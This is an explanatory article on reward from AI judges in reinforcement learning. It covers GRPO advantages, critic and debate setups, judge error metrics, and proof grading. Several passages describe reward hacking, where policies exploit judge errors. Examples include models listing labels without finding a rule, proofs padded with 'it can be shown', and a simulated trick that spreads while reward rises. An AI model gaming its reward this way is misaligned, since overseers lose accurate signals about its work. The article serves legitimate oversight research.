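# The critic's job of rejecting wrong answers when AI judges assign reward

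## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward, and what a critic adds

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring what it produces. A language model writes answers to a question, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

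In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often supply the reward by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples of work that can't be checked this way. In such fields, developers rely on human experts or on a second language model, the judge, which reads each answer and rules on it. The judge is faster and cheaper than people, but it accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, and the policy (the model being trained) learns from the wrong verdicts just as it does from the correct ones. One proposed remedy is to add a third model, the critic, which examines the answer and gives its findings to the judge.

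### The training loop

A common recipe for turning verdicts into learning is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it, and *APR* (2026), a paper on cutting redundant steps from models' reasoning, calls it the current mainstream method. The policy answers the same question several times, and because each attempt involves some randomness, the answers differ. Each answer then receives a reward, which is 1 or 0 if the judge can only accept or reject. From these rewards the software computes an "advantage" for every answer:

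advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Limits on the size of each update keep the policy from changing too abruptly. The cycle then repeats with new questions and the updated policy.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and the judge accepts 12. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. If three of the 12 accepted answers are wrong, they receive the same +0.58 as the nine right ones, because the formula uses only the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepts all 16, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025) points out this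 weakness of the method. If the judge accepts most wrong answers but not all of them, the policy does learn, but some of what it learns is wrong.

The scale of this training explains the appeal of automatic judges. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained one model for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. DeepSeek scored them with fixed rules and kept learned scoring models away from reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the policy finds features that raise the score without making the answer better. For general questions, where rules were not enough, the company used learned scorers for a later model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. Those scorers produced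 only a number, while the judges in the debate experiments read the problem and reason about it before they rule. This may make the judges harder to fool, but they can still be fooled.

### What the judge gets to see

Three roles recur from here on. The proposer produces the answer; when the verdicts serve as rewards, the proposer is usually the policy itself. The critic sees that answer and says whether it is right or wrong, with reasons. The judge rules on the proposer's answer, and its ruling becomes the reward. (In older reinforcement learning "critic" means something else, a component that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that component.)

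Researchers usually choose a weaker model as the judge on purpose. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the weak judge represents that supervisor. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was both proposer and critic, and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. On a set of logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% alone, while Gemini 3 Flash could solve 12.5%.

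The material the judge reads before ruling can vary. In a toy task, the proposer must write a program that finds the largest number in a list. Its program keeps a running maximum that starts at zero, so it fails on any list of only negative numbers.

In answer-only judging, the judge sees the problem and the program and must find the defect without help. This is the simplest form of AI feedback, and the source paper calls it opening-only consultancy.

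Open consultancy adds the proposer's own defence. The proposer might explain that the program reads every element and keeps the largest so far, which sounds reassuring but doesn't address the starting value.

In single-critique debate ("opening-only debate" in the source paper), the judge sees the answer and one message from the critic. For example, the critic might write that the program prints 0 for the list −3, −1 when it should print −1. A judge that would never have thought of this input can still work through it by hand.

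In full proposer-critic debate, both sides keep arguing. Elasky and colleagues' experiments had two further rounds, and neither model could change sides. Both models spoke at the same time in each round, so neither saw the other's current speech.

The transcript gets longer across these four arrangements, but the informative comparisons are between pairs that differ only in the critic: single-critique debate against answer-only judging, and full debate against open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues kept the proposer's initial answer the same across matched arrangements, so a change in the verdict comes from the added text rather than from an initial answer that happened to be better.

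*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, uses a critic that may agree with the proposer. When they presented the work in an online post, the debate researcher Julian Michael replied that it sounded less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader". They accepted that their form of debate is not adversarial. A grader that rejects more wrong answers would still be useful for assigning reward, but their results don't show what would happen if the critic were rewarded for winning.

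### Counting a judge's mistakes

If a judge of fair quality grades 100 answers, of which 61 are right and 39 are wrong, each verdict falls into one of four categories.

| | Answer is right (61) | Answer is wrong (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | Correct acceptance: 55 | False acceptance: 13 |
| Judge rejects | False rejection: 6 | Correct rejection: 26 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 13 out of 39, or 33%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 6 out of 61, or 10%. Elasky and colleagues instead report both errors as shares of all the answers judged, which would put this judge's false acceptances at 13% rather than 33%.

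Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 55 plus 26 out of 100, or 81%. It is the most familiar measure, but it can mislead when applied to judges because it depends on how often the proposer is right. A judge that accepts everything scores 61%, which looks like modest skill but only reflects the proposer's 61 right answers. With a proposer that is right nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90%.

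Macro-F1, the main measure in the May 2026 paper, guards against this by scoring the judge separately on right and wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by that figure plus all the judge's mistakes, which gives 110 ÷ (110 + 19), or 0.85. The score for wrong answers uses correct rejections in the same way, which gives 52 ÷ (52 + 19), or 0.73. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.79. The judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.76 on right answers and zero on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

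Elasky and colleagues defend their choice of measure with almost exactly this case, a judge with 60.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.378, figures they attribute to Claude Opus 4.5 judging under consultancy. But the counts in their paper show that this judge rejected some answers, so the case is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

Youden's J is simpler to calculate. It is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, so the judge in the table scores 1 − 0.33 − 0.10, or 0.57. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, however often it accepts answers.

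| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 81% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Accepts everything | 61% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.49 | 0 |

The bottom two rows show a weakness in macro-F1. Both judges ignore the answers, yet the coin scores 0.49 and the constant yes 0.38, because macro-F1 favours a balanced mix of verdicts even when they are uninformative. Michael criticised the paper on this point, arguing that if consultancy merely makes a judge say yes more often, debate could look better without giving the judge any information. The objection is fair, and the authors responded by recomputing their comparisons with J.

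*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Meta, makes the general case for J. It starts from the use of judges to compare models. If a model's true share of right answers rises by ten points, the share that a judge accepts rises by ten points multiplied by J. The judge in the example would show that improvement as 5.7 points, and either of the two ignorant judges would show no improvement at all. The paper also describes two real judges that looked for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of the responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the rest. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on both accuracy and macro-F1, but the first had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. The balanced accuracy of the title is J put on a more familiar scale by adding one and dividing by two.

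J is limited too, because it weighs the two error rates equally. A judge that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 33% of right ones would also score 0.57. None of these measures can establish whether those two judges would train equally good policies.

### From debate to a single critique

The idea of having one model find fault with another goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns arguing, a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. They hoped this would work because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim they treated as empirical and tested only in a small experiment on images of digits. Early trials in which people judged short debates about a story found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues (2023),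 in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then got better judgments from longer debates between humans, and Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between language models beat consultancy. In both studies the judge could not read the story, so part of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting passages the judge lacked.

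A judge that assigns rewards can normally see the whole problem and the whole answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) moved closer to that situation with questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but when the judge had all the information, it did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. The main comparison used assigned consultancy, in which the experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues thought this probably made consultancy a weak baseline. Fabien Roger had argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that researchers should let the consultant choose its answer, partly because ordinary training from human feedback already works much like that, with the model picking an answer and trying to make it convincing.

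Elasky and Nakasako gave every participant that freedom in February 2026, and the results were mostly negative. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When there were two proposers, judges tended to conclude that one of them must be right even when both were wrong. Elasky and Nakasako later attributed part of the failure to coding problems with ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. For the May 2026 paper, they changed the problems and focused on one proposer facing one critic, a format that helped the judge in three of five pairings.

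### The three claims

Elasky and colleagues draw three claims from that work, and each needs its own test.

The first is that accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than rejecting a right one. On their account, a false acceptance teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. They trained no policy, so this is a prediction about training and not an observation. Under GRPO, a false rejection can also make the right answer less likely, because in a group with mixed verdicts a rejected answer scores below the average. Are false acceptances still more damaging when this effect is included, and does the difference appear when researchers train policies on faulty verdicts?

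They also claim that consultancy makes judges agree more with the proposer whether or not the proposer is right. An honest explanation could also help a judge recognise a correct answer it would otherwise have rejected. Testing the claim therefore requires measuring whether the judge also accepts more wrong answers, and how many more, when it reads the defence as well as the answer.

Elasky and colleagues describe the critic as "less a second solver than a falsification mechanism". A second solver works out its own answer and compares it with the proposer's. A falsifier looks for a checkable reason why the given answer fails, like the list of negative numbers in the toy task. If the critic helps mainly by falsifying answers, it might be useful on problems that it cannot solve itself, but if it is really solving the problem again, it should help only on problems that it can solve.

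## Two things "rewarding flawed reasoning" can mean

The claim that false acceptances teach a policy to tolerate flawed reasoning conflates two errors. A judge might accept a wrong final answer, or it might accept a right one that the policy reached through an invalid step, such as assuming what it had to prove. Both errors can do harm because a reward reinforces the reasoning in an attempt along with its answer, but a perfect answer key would prevent only the first.

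In their May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues scored only the end product. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a logic puzzle answer if its grid matched the solution exactly. A judge that accepted a correct grid that the proposer had derived from a mistaken rule would have made no error by this standard.

### What the reward is meant to track

Whether that judge made an error depends on what the designer wanted to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker gives. Designers usually intend to reward a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that this is "already a choice". If the designer intends to reward valid reasoning instead, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance, even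 though the checker's behavior hasn't changed.

The choice can greatly change a judge's error rates. Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions. In 60 the final number is right and the argument is sound, in 20 the number is right but a step is invalid, and in 20 the number is wrong. A checker that compares the number with an answer key accepts 80, while one that reads the argument accepts only the 60 sound solutions.

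| Intended reward | Answer-key checker | Argument checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right final number | No errors | False rejection rate 25% |
| Valid reasoning | False acceptance rate 50% | No errors |

The answer-key checker accepts 50% of bad solutions when reasoning counts, because the 20 lucky solutions are then among the 40 bad ones. If only the final answer matters, the argument checker wrongly rejects those same 20 solutions, which are 25% of the 80 right answers. Counting reasoning lowers the answer-key checker's Youden's J from 1 to 0.5, though its verdicts stay the same.

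The first standard may be good enough for someone who needs a number. It also suits programming fairly well, because users run the program without relying on the reasoning that produced it. It fits experimental design badly, because a proposed experiment has no final answer to check separately from the argument for it. A confound in the design (an outside factor that could explain the result) makes the proposal bad.

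### The sweets and the concave sequence

Elasky and colleagues encountered the problem in pilot debates on mathematics and describe two of them in an appendix to their paper. Both debates used Qwen3.5-122B, a model from Alibaba, as proposer and critic.

One problem from OlymMATH-Hard, an olympiad-level collection, was to find how many sweets a group of 25 students requires. The proposer took "regardless of how many questions" to mean that the students could fall into groups in any way. It picked what it treated as the worst case, with 25 groups, and added the numbers from 0 to 24 to get 300. The critic called the derivation "logically sound" and reported that it had verified the arithmetic. The addition is correct, but the official answer is not 300. Elasky and colleagues attribute the failure to the reading of the problem, which the critic never tested independently.

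The other problem was an inequality about concave sequences, which are lists of numbers where each term is at least the average of its two neighbours. The proposer looked for the sequence that maximises a certain ratio. It argued that the later terms should be small, that the fastest permitted fall is a steady one, and that the best sequence therefore falls in a straight line. The final number was right, but the solution depended on this last claim, and the proposer supported it only with an intuition about the shape. It didn't show that no other concave sequence gives a larger ratio. The critic restated the claim, added a similar intuition about putting weight on the early terms, and accepted it before doing the arithmetic.

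With an answer key as the standard, the critic was wrong about the sweets and right about the sequence. With valid reasoning as the standard, it was wrong both times. (The claim about the straight line may well be true, given that the number came out right, so a lenient grader might call this an omitted proof and forgive part of it.)

The appendix gives these cases as the reason for leaving final-answer mathematics out of the paper. The authors argue that when the graded number and the visible reasoning don't match, they can't tell from the experiment which verdict to trust. Only the concave sequence supports this argument. In the sweets problem, a careful reader would agree with the answer key that 300 is wrong. The critic missed a mistake, and an experiment scored on final answers would record that miss correctly. The two cases are also hand-picked, so they can't show how often either problem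 arises.

A month later, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics after all. The June 2026 update to their online post reports debates on between 721 and 745 problems per pairing, drawn from three collections that include OlymMATH-Hard, the source of the sweets problem. They say they added mathematics "to bolster our results", and they group it with code and logic as domains with "an easily scorable final answer". They don't return to the objection from the appendix. They found that machine-generated labels in the answer keys were often wrong, so they corrected the labels in one mathematics collection and abandoned another.

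Better answer keys make it easier to count the wrong answers a judge accepts, but they don't help detect a correct number reached through an unproved step. The addition is reasonable for testing whether a critic helps a judge spot wrong final answers, and the mathematics results are evidence only on that question.

### How often a right answer hides bad reasoning

The distinction matters in practice when right answers come with bad reasoning, and how often they do depends on the model and the difficulty of the problems. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from under a tenth of right answers to nearly all of them.

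The most careful count is in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Its 13 hired graders had experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or of the final stages of national selection for it. In one part of the study, they read solutions in which a model had reached the right answer, drawn from 112 problems from contests that test only the final answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its accuracy when a valid proof was also required. OpenAI's o3 had a similar score on final answers but lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of its answers contained a correct proof, so roughly a third of its right answers lacked one.

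The graders also made mistakes. Two graders reading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each grader errs on about 5% of proofs. That error rate matters for Gemini's 8% but can't explain o3's much larger drop. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked a flaw, so the true shares of bad proofs may be higher than reported.

The older models did far worse on harder problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from IMO shortlists. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. For o3-mini the figure was 14.3%, and for three other models, including DeepSeek-R1, it was zero. The two nonzero percentages match one in eight and one in seven, so they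 may rest on very few right answers. The models are also long out of date, so their figures shouldn't be applied to current ones.

For reinforcement learning, it matters more how many such solutions receive a reward during training. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on training models that read both images and text, counted them in one pass through the training data. Of about 230,000 responses, 20,600 (8.9%) matched the answer key but contained mistaken reasoning, according to a judge model with extra context. Ordinary answer checking would have rewarded all 20,600. The same judge approved about 112,000 responses. If all of those also matched the key, about 15% of the matching responses had bad reasoning. Because a model identified the flaws, the count includes that model's mistakes.

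*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the kinds of flaw that are common in problems like the one about concave sequences. Logical gaps were the most frequent, with an average failure rate of 85.0% across models, followed by generalising from a few toy cases, at 59.7%. Larger models were steadily better at finding the right answer, but they improved much less reliably when the steps also had to be valid.

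Training on final answers can encourage flawed reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark meant to test whether models can find a general rule, but its checker scores only the labels they predict. Models trained with such rewards learned to list the labels without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Grading the whole proof

The obvious alternative is to have the judge read each argument and reward only the sound ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a system of this kind built by DeepSeek. DeepSeek wanted a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which may have no final number to compare with an answer key.

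They began with 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with small errors or omitted details 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap 0. They then trained a judge to list the problems in a proof and score it. The judge's reward was one minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score, so it received 1 for an exact match and 0.5 if it was off by half a point.

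A judge that gave a bad proof the correct score of 0 still received the full reward even if the faults it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues fixed this by training a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the judge's objections are real and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented objection now lowered the judge's reward even when its score was right. The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the judge had been trained to raise that rating, so part of the gain could reflect a better fit to what the meta-verifier rates highly.

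The judge's scores then became the main part of the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own work, because Shao and colleagues had noticed that it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. Its reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and an honest self-assessment at 0.24. As the proofs improved, the researchers ran the judge many times on each new one and used the meta-verifier to check any objections. If no objection was confirmed, they labelled the proof correct and used it to train the next judge. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

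For the hardest problems, the system searched until a proof passed all 64 checks or the search reached its limit. Mathematicians assessed the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. These results show that a judge of whole proofs can be good enough to train on.

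A judge that scores proofs can still be fooled. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its model M2 against a single judge that used a marking scheme. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares that judge's scores with those of an independent scorer. Proofs that the training judge rated highly and the independent scorer rated very low grew from about 2.9% of samples to 8.0% during training. The proofs also nearly tripled in length, and at difficult points the model wrote phrases like "it can be shown" instead of giving the derivation. The concave-sequence solution has the same fault, and here the model was rewarded for it. For the next model, MiniMax sent each proof to three differently configured judges and used the lowest score. *MaxProof* reports 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 IMO, but that result also depended on an extensive search over candidate proofs, so it doesn't isolate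 the effect of the stricter judging.

### Which error the experiments measure

Grading proofs is expensive, which helps explain why few researchers do it. Dekoninck and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 89.3% of proofs correctly, close to the rate at which human graders agree, but running it on their 292 test proofs cost about $118. Giving the judges an official solution made no significant difference, so an answer key is little help in finding a bad step. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to build a benchmark from proof problems. The researchers considered the leading models too expensive to use, and the three cheaper ones they tried were too inaccurate or too biased towards particular models' proofs, so they went back to problems with final answers.

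Most experiments on faulty rewards also score the final answer rather than the reasoning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately rewards wrong numbers within a set distance of the true one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a critic against each other on mathematics, and the judge must rule on the final answer "rather than the correctness of the reasoning". The code and logic experiments score answers with tests and exact grids, respectively.

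In this research, then, a false acceptance is almost always a wrong number, program or grid that the judge accepted. The experiments can show what happens when a policy is rewarded for wrong answers, but they provide much less evidence about a policy rewarded for right answers it can't justify. Good criticism can also count as an error. If a critic had objected to the unproved step in the concave-sequence solution and persuaded the judge, the result would have been a false rejection.

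## Why accepting a wrong answer might cost more than rejecting a right one

Elasky and colleagues call the endorsement of wrong answers "the most important error type for reward modeling", and they defend this in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- A false acceptance reinforces a wrong answer.
- A false rejection only withholds reward from a right answer.
- Reinforcing an error does more harm than withholding a reward.

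Whether all three premises hold during training depends on which wrong answers the judge accepts. They seem obvious for one verdict on one answer, but a policy learns from millions of verdicts, and a judge that accepts some wrong answers also rejects many other wrong ones.

The simplest case is a judge that errs at random. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on other features of the question or the text. Such a judge is like an examiner who always knows the right answer but sometimes ticks the wrong box.

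### When the judge errs at random

Let c be the chance that the policy's answer is right. A right answer earns a reward of 1 unless the judge falsely rejects it, so on average it earns one minus the false rejection rate. A wrong answer earns something only when the judge slips, so on average it earns the false acceptance rate. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives:

expected reward = c × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − c) × false acceptance rate

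Collecting the terms that contain c turns this into:

expected reward = false acceptance rate + J × c

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the same formula. The term at the front is reward that the policy collects however bad its answers are, which seems to confirm that false acceptance is the special danger. But the group average that GRPO subtracts contains the same term. In a large group, what remains on average is:

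right answer: J × (1 − c)

wrong answer: −J × c

The gap between them is J, so taking ten points off either error rate widens it by the same 0.1.

Suppose the policy writes 100 answers, of which 25 are right, and the judge's error rate is 20% on both right and wrong answers. The judge accepts 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.35. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.65 and each rejected one has −0.35. The argument is right that training reinforces the 15 accepted wrong answers, but the judge also rejects 60 wrong answers. The advantages of all 75 wrong answers sum to 15 × 0.65 − 60 × 0.35, or −11.25, while those of the right answers sum to +11.25. Training therefore moves the policy away from wrong answers overall. If the judge's errors are random, nothing in the text distinguishes the 15 accepted wrong answers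 from the 60 rejected ones, so the policy can't learn to write more of the accepted kind.

### Purity of reward and speed of learning

Of the 35 rewards in this example, 15 (43%) go to wrong answers. A developer who could halve only one of the error rates might reasonably consider that share first when choosing which one.

| Right answers per 100 | Judge | Right rewarded | Wrong rewarded | Wrong share of rewards | J | J ÷ standard deviation |
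|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Both rates 20% | 20 | 15 | 43% | 0.6 | 1.26 |
| 25 | False acceptance halved | 20 | 7.5 | 27% | 0.7 | 1.57 |
| 25 | False rejection halved | 22.5 | 15 | 40% | 0.7 | 1.45 |
| 75 | Both rates 20% | 60 | 5 | 8% | 0.6 | 1.26 |
| 75 | False acceptance halved | 60 | 2.5 | 4% | 0.7 | 1.45 |
| 75 | False rejection halved | 67.5 | 5 | 7% | 0.7 | 1.57 |

With 25 right answers, halving the false acceptance rate cuts the share of rewards going to wrong answers to 27%, while halving the false rejection rate barely changes it. But either change raises J to 0.7 and increases the combined push towards right answers from 11.25 to 13.125.

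Which of these figures matters depends on the training method. Some methods discard the rejected answers and train the model to imitate the accepted ones, so purity matters most. A model that reproduced the accepted mix exactly would be right 57% of the time with the original judge, 73% with fewer false acceptances and 60% with fewer false rejections. Under a group average, the rejected answers also affect training, and the extra right answers the judge accepts help as much as the extra wrong ones it rejects. When 75 of 100 answers are right, purity matters less even for imitation, because there are few wrong answers to accept.

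The last column adds GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step left out so far. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap then becomes J divided by that standard deviation. The standard deviation is largest when the judge accepts half the answers and shrinks as its verdicts become one-sided. For a given share of right answers, learning speed in the paper's model is proportional to this gap. On the hard question, halving false acceptance raises the gap by 25% and halving false rejection raises it by 15%. On the easy question, the figures are 15% and 25%. So for random errors, false acceptance slows learning somewhat more than false rejection where right answers are rare, and somewhat less where they are common.

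In the paper's own training runs, false acceptances hurt slightly more than false rejections at equal J. The formula predicts this direction, because the policy began with only about 13% of its answers right. The paper instead connects the result to its analysis of late training, but that analysis suggests the opposite. Once nearly every answer is right, the remaining errors disappear more slowly under a judge that makes false rejections than under one that makes only false acceptances.

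The "fate" in the title refers to where training ends up. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero whenever J is positive, and random errors only slow this down. A judge with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. These results assume unlimited training time and no penalty for moving too far from the original model, though such a penalty is common. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with the penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, so more steps can't recover all of the loss. The harm still depends on both error rates together.

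### What a false rejection does to a right answer

In imitation training, rejecting a right answer only withholds reward, because the answer is dropped. GRPO instead gives the rejected answer a negative advantage, which trains the model away from it. In the example with 25 right answers, a right answer that the judge rejects gets an advantage of −0.73. With 75 right answers, it gets −1.36, while a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets +0.73. On an easy question, one false rejection therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than one false acceptance does.

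In the extreme case, the judge rejects one answer in a group of 16 right ones. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, although all 16 are equally right. One false acceptance among 16 wrong answers gets +3.87. A false rejection merely withholds a reward only when the judge rejects the entire group, since every advantage is then zero.

This also means that two judges with the same error rates can produce different training signals. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares ways of flipping verdicts at random. If a fault reverses every verdict in a group at once, it reverses every advantage, so a 10% chance of such a fault reduces each answer's average advantage by 20%. In a group of 16 right answers, the fault has no effect because the rewards are still equal. Flipping verdicts individually at the same rate can give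 some of those right answers lower rewards than others. The expected rewards are the same either way, but the advantages differ because GRPO calculates the average and standard deviation from the actual rewards in each group.

The points so far count against the argument that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Wrong answers as a group become less likely during training even though the judge accepts some of them, rejecting a right answer can do active harm, and neither error is always worse.

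### Errors the policy can steer towards

The argument also requires that the policy can learn to produce what the judge wrongly accepts. It can't if the errors are random, because random errors by definition don't depend on the text. But an AI judge bases its verdicts on the text and tends to give similar texts similar verdicts. If a confident tone or a familiar-looking method gets a wrong answer accepted once, it will probably do so again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls an error systematic when it depends on the question or the answer. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

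Ordinary attempts at the hard question earn 0.35 on average. Suppose that 1% of the policy's output is one kind of wrong answer, such as a program that opens by listing tests it has supposedly passed, and that the judge accepts 90% of these. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each new policy reproduces the mix of answers the judge accepted from the last one. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 rare ones and 3,465 of the 9,900 others. The rare kind therefore makes up 2.5% of the accepted answers and of the next policy's output. If ordinary attempts continued to earn 0.35, its share would then rise to 6%, 15%, 31% and, after five rounds, 53%.

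The mix of ordinary attempts also changes, though, because the same selection favours right answers, which earn 0.8, over ordinary wrong ones, which earn 0.2. When all three kinds of answer compete, the result emerges more slowly and is more misleading.

| Round | Right | Ordinary wrong | Rare kind of wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 74.3% | 1.0% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 55.7% | 41.8% | 2.5% | 0.55 |
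| 5 | 93.0% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 70.1% | 0.0% | 29.9% | 0.83 |
| 30 | 42.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 6.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.89 |

Training appears to succeed for five rounds, but then the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Testing the judge before training would have revealed little wrong, because the kind of wrong answer that fools it is rare at that stage, raising its false acceptance rate only from 20% to 21% and leaving J at 0.59. But J depends on the answers being judged. By round five, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are of the kind that fools the judge, and J has fallen just below zero.

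This outcome depends partly on how often the judge rejects right answers. Because it accepts only 80% of them, a kind of wrong answer that it accepts 90% of the time receives more reward on average. If the judge rejected 5% of right answers instead of 20%, their average reward would be 0.95. The rare kind of wrong answer would then peak at about 3% of the output and die away, even though the judge would still accept it 90% of the time. A developer worried about exploitation therefore has a reason to reduce false rejections too.

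GRPO doesn't copy the accepted mix, and a trick would spread more slowly at first under it, because answers that the policy seldom writes contribute little to each update. If ordinary attempts stay at 0.35, Rad and colleagues' equation implies that going from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the time needed to go from 1% to 50%. The policy must also find the trick before it can spread. The DeepSeek-R1 run used 512 answers per step, so a trick used in 1% of answers would appear about five times per step, while one used in a millionth of answers would appear about five times in the whole run.

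Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such growth happens for a judge that never rejects a right answer. They follow the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, and find that it grows whenever this sum is positive:

leakage + q × d²

Here d measures the distance between two changes to the model's parameters, the one that would best raise the probability of right answers and the one that would best raise the probability of accepted wrong ones. The second term is never negative. It reflects the influence of accepted wrong answers on each update, which is self-reinforcing because it grows in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones favour the accepted wrong answers even more. If those changes favour right answers most, leakage is negative and can outweigh the second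 term.

Growth is therefore possible but not inevitable, and it depends on the starting point. Moya and colleagues ran simulations with a very simple policy in which 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness improved along with the reward when the share started at 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

Their theory covers the direction of change at a given moment and doesn't predict a whole training run. Gupta and Joshi, whose literature search ended in September 2026, still list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the field's largest gap. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the broader question of why some model traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and offers a formal framework for measuring the pressures behind this.

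False acceptances may also be harder to notice. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitoring program can detect them from the training record alone, even if it includes every answer, every verdict and all the model's parameters, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. Someone has to check some of the answers by other means. A judge that rejects too much poses the same problem in principle, but its low rewards give developers a reason to look, while a judge that the policy has learned to fool produces high rewards.

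Some systematic false acceptances are not exploitable. Weak tests for a programming task may miss a particular bug every time, but the policy may have no way to learn which bugs they miss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no growth in such errors during training on programming tasks with weak test suites. The policy may also improve honestly at the task faster than it learns to use a trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, phrases that were initially rare and tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer, even though the checker rewarded every answer containing them. The analysis of random errors may be the better guide in these cases.

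### Errors the policy can steer away from

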